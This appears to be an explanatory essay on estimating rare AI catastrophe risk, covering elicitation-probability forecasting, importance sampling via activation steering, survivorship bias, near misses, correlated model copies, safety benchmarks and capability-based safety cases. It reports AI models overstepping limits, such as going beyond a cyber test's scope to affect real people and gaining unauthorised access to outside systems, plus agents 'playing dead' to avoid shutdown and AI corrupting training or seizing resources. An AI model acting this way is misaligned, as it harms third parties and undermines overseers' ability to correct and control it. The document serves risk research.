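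The mismatch between testing and use is especially large for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They propose getting more information from each query. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a single test will almost certainly record a refusal. Sampling many answers, or directly calculating the probability of a particular answer, reveals the 0.1% chance of a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability.

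If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). Much of this risk often comes from a few extreme queries, which a small test set is unlikely to include. The method therefore fits a curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extends it to larger numbers of queries. For example, if the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in 1,000 about 10⁻⁵, the exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. The method assumes it shrinks by another sixth with each further tenfold increase in queries. The most dangerous query in 100,000 should then have an exponent of about 3.5, or a one in 3,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour.

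Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest chance that any single query, among up to 90,000, would elicit the harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted one distribution to all the queries, was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output, made from 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

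These warnings are useful, but deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask.

For each of 313 harmful requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers and compared them with a single answer generated by always choosing the most likely next word. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

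| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a request produces no harmful answers in 10,000 tries, the true rate could still be up to 0.03% by the rule of three, or 300 harmful answers if a million people send it.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to make such estimates from fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original was on average 1/2,000 as likely to give them. The estimated rate is 0.2 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of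 including no harmful ones. The method's estimates matched those made from 10 to 20 times as many samples from the original model. They will be too low if the altered model rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original can give.

Both methods work because sampling a dangerous answer in a laboratory does no damage, so researchers can do it thousands of times. This lets them estimate how often a model gives such answers, but somebody still has to judge how often such an answer leads to a disaster.

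### Records that only survivors keep

Suppose 1,000 machines each have a 1% chance of permanent failure at every step. After 300 steps, about 49 are still running. An analyst who collects records only from those machines will find 14,700 machine-steps without a failure. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the hazard of 0.02% per step, about a fiftieth of the true value. If the analyst includes the failed machines, the records show 951 failures in about 95,100 machine-steps, which is 1% per step.

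The rule assumes that a failure would have appeared in the data. This is true for an observer who chooses a machine before it starts and follows it for 300 steps, so the machine's survival is evidence of a low hazard. But an observer who chooses from the machines still in service could not have seen a failure, because none of those machines has spent any time in the failed state, whatever its hazard. If a disaster would kill everyone able to read the records, every reader is in this second position. Philosophers disagree about how much such readers can infer from their own survival.

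Records are also a poor guide to which states are irrecoverable. If a system recovered from a state, that state was recoverable at least once. But a system that has never failed has no past example of an irrecoverable state, although it may be in one now.

A long period without accidents may not contain a relevant trial. MIRI distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre. If a refinery runs for ten years without needing its emergency valve, the valve has had no trials, and the rule of three gives no upper bound on its failure rate.

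### What near misses add

A near miss is an event that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. If every catastrophe has to begin with a precursor of this kind, then

rate of catastrophe = rate of precursors × share of precursors that become catastrophes.

Precursors are common enough to count, but counting them does not tighten the upper limit on the catastrophe rate if none has led to a catastrophe. Suppose 10,000 runs include 500 precursors and no catastrophe. The precursor rate is about 5%, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/500, or 0.6%, on the share of precursors that become catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives 0.03%, the same as the limit of 3/10,000 calculated from the runs alone.

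As with the strained machine, lowering the limit requires outside evidence about the second factor. If laboratory tests show that one precursor in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe, the estimated rate falls to five in a million. This assumes that precursors in the laboratory are as dangerous as those in operation. Using *SafetyDrift*'s risk levels to estimate the chance of a catastrophe would require the same kind of evidence.

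Recent tests of AI models have produced many precursors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate under these conditions is about 10% to 36%. The model had internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use may be very different. The runs also provide little evidence about how often such an action would lead to something much worse.

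Precursors are hard to find in operating records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of them. A later search of about 481 million found all four and no others as severe. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but only 9.2 million of the transcripts contained possible signs of internet access. The four incidents are also closer to a single accident than to four independent ones, because all came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

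When a search of transcripts finds no incidents, the strength of that evidence depends on what share of incidents the search detects. If it detects half, finding none in a million transcripts is as informative as finding none in a perfect search of half a million. Detecting all four of four known incidents is encouraging but still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 47%.

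Statistical models can combine signals from operating records, but they can't measure the harm itself. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that infers hidden levels of risk from a deployed AI's interactions. They acknowledge that users need a separate measure of harm, suited to their field, before they can act on its ratings.

### Why copies are not independent trials

If a developer runs a million copies of one model for a year without a catastrophe, the year may count as only one trial. The copies have the same weights and often the same software, so one input can cause the same error in all of them. If they fail only in response to an event that reaches every copy, such as a faulty update, the 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly risk is 95% after one year without a catastrophe and 26% after ten. The rule of three would give a limit of three in a million per copy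 per year, but it assumes that the copies fail independently.

Most cases lie between these extremes. If the outcomes of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average rate, n copies are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, a million copies are worth about 100, and adding more copies does not help. The same problem affects tests that repeat one task. The 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5 provide much more information about that particular challenge than about cybersecurity work in general.

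Correlation between failures also changes the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose that each of a million copies has a one in a million chance of failing in a year. If they fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails and practically no chance that all of them do. If they always fail together, both chances are one in a million. Independent failures are therefore more dangerous when a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, but shared failures are more dangerous when working copies could stop a failed one from causing a catastrophe.

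Extra trials also do not protect against differences between testing and use. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that shuts down in one MDP will also do so in a similar one. Shutdown is an absorbing state here, but a safe one. If all near-optimal policies in the first MDP take fewer than N steps on average to shut down, then policies close enough to optimal in a sufficiently similar MDP take fewer than N + 1, provided that they do not "play dead". Playing dead means entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change by the paper's measure of similarity, yet the agent may then never shut down. No number of trials in the first MDP would reveal this, because the state does not exist there.

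### What safety benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning mostly report averages. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) lists the usual measures as the mean reward per episode, the mean cost per episode and the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the cost rate is occupancy. The paper also lists conditional value-at-risk, which averages over only the worst episodes.

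Eckel and colleagues object that these measures treat one long violation like many short ones. They instead divide the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length. They then take the highest value from each batch of episodes and average these values over a period of training. In a 50-step episode, eight unsafe steps in a row score 0.16, while 25 separate one-step violations score 0.02.

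The measure suits harm that depends on duration, such as overheating or power cuts at the hospital with a two-hour battery, but not failures that matter on first contact. One unsafe step scores 0.02, the same as 25 separate one-step entries into the unsafe zone. If the first contact ends the episode, the longest unsafe run is always one step, so the score depends only on the episode's length. A robot that destroys itself at step 5 scores 0.2, and one that does so at step 50 scores 0.02.

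The paper's results show how much the answers to the two questions can differ. In the hardest of its four main test environments, agents had to move towards a target without crossing a forbidden zone. The first column of figures covers the worst tenth of batches in the last third of training, and the second covers the finished policies. Lower figures are safer in both.

| Algorithm | Longest-run score | Mean unsafe steps per episode |
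|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 0.19 | 9.00 |
| CPO | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.47 | 6.29 |
| WCSAC | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| SAC-LB | 0.56 | 0 |

The two rankings are exactly opposite, partly because agents still experiment during training. But TRPO-Lag, which has the best longest-run score, learned to go straight through the zone, so it would be destroyed in every episode if contact were fatal. When a single contact is fatal, a benchmark should report the share of episodes with at least one contact and the number of episodes.

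### When average performance is enough

In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described when developers can rely on a system's average behaviour. He called a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. For a setting to be low-stakes, harm must build up more slowly than developers can detect and correct it, and the AI systems must be unable to corrupt the training process or seize resources from people in the meantime.

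We can put rough numbers on the first requirement. Let L be the largest loss that one decision can cause and D the number of decisions made before a correction takes effect. A fault can cause a total loss of at most LD. Suppose a translation service handles 10,000 documents a day, each error costs at most £5, and a correction takes a week. The total loss is then at most £350,000. A large company could treat this as low-stakes and judge the service by its average error rate. If one mistranslated dose could kill a patient, the setting would be high-stakes, even at the same error rate.

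D has to include the decisions of every copy of the model. If the service grows a thousandfold and corrections still take a week, the possible loss rises to £350 million. A setting can therefore become high-stakes without any change in the model.

Retraining returns the system to normal after a fault, as repair does for the power supply. When a single failure would prevent retraining, developers need evidence about the first failure rather than the average.

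### A safety claim based on limited ability

For the strongest AI models, much of this evidence concerns what the models can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

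The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

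Evidence that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe can put an upper limit on the risk without millions of trials. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if the model is able to cause it, acts to cause it and gets past the safeguards. If there is at most a 1% chance that the model is able, the total risk is at most 1%, even if the other two conditions are certain to hold. A 1% risk is still high for a catastrophe on the largest scale, so the evidence that the model lacks the ability has to be very strong.

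The argument must also be made again for each more capable model. If the chance that a new model is able to cause a catastrophe rises to 50%, the limit on the total risk rises to 50% too. The old model's clean record cannot lower that limit, because a model that was unable to cause a catastrophe provided no trials of what an able one would do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers a different threat, AI that speeds up AI research. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.
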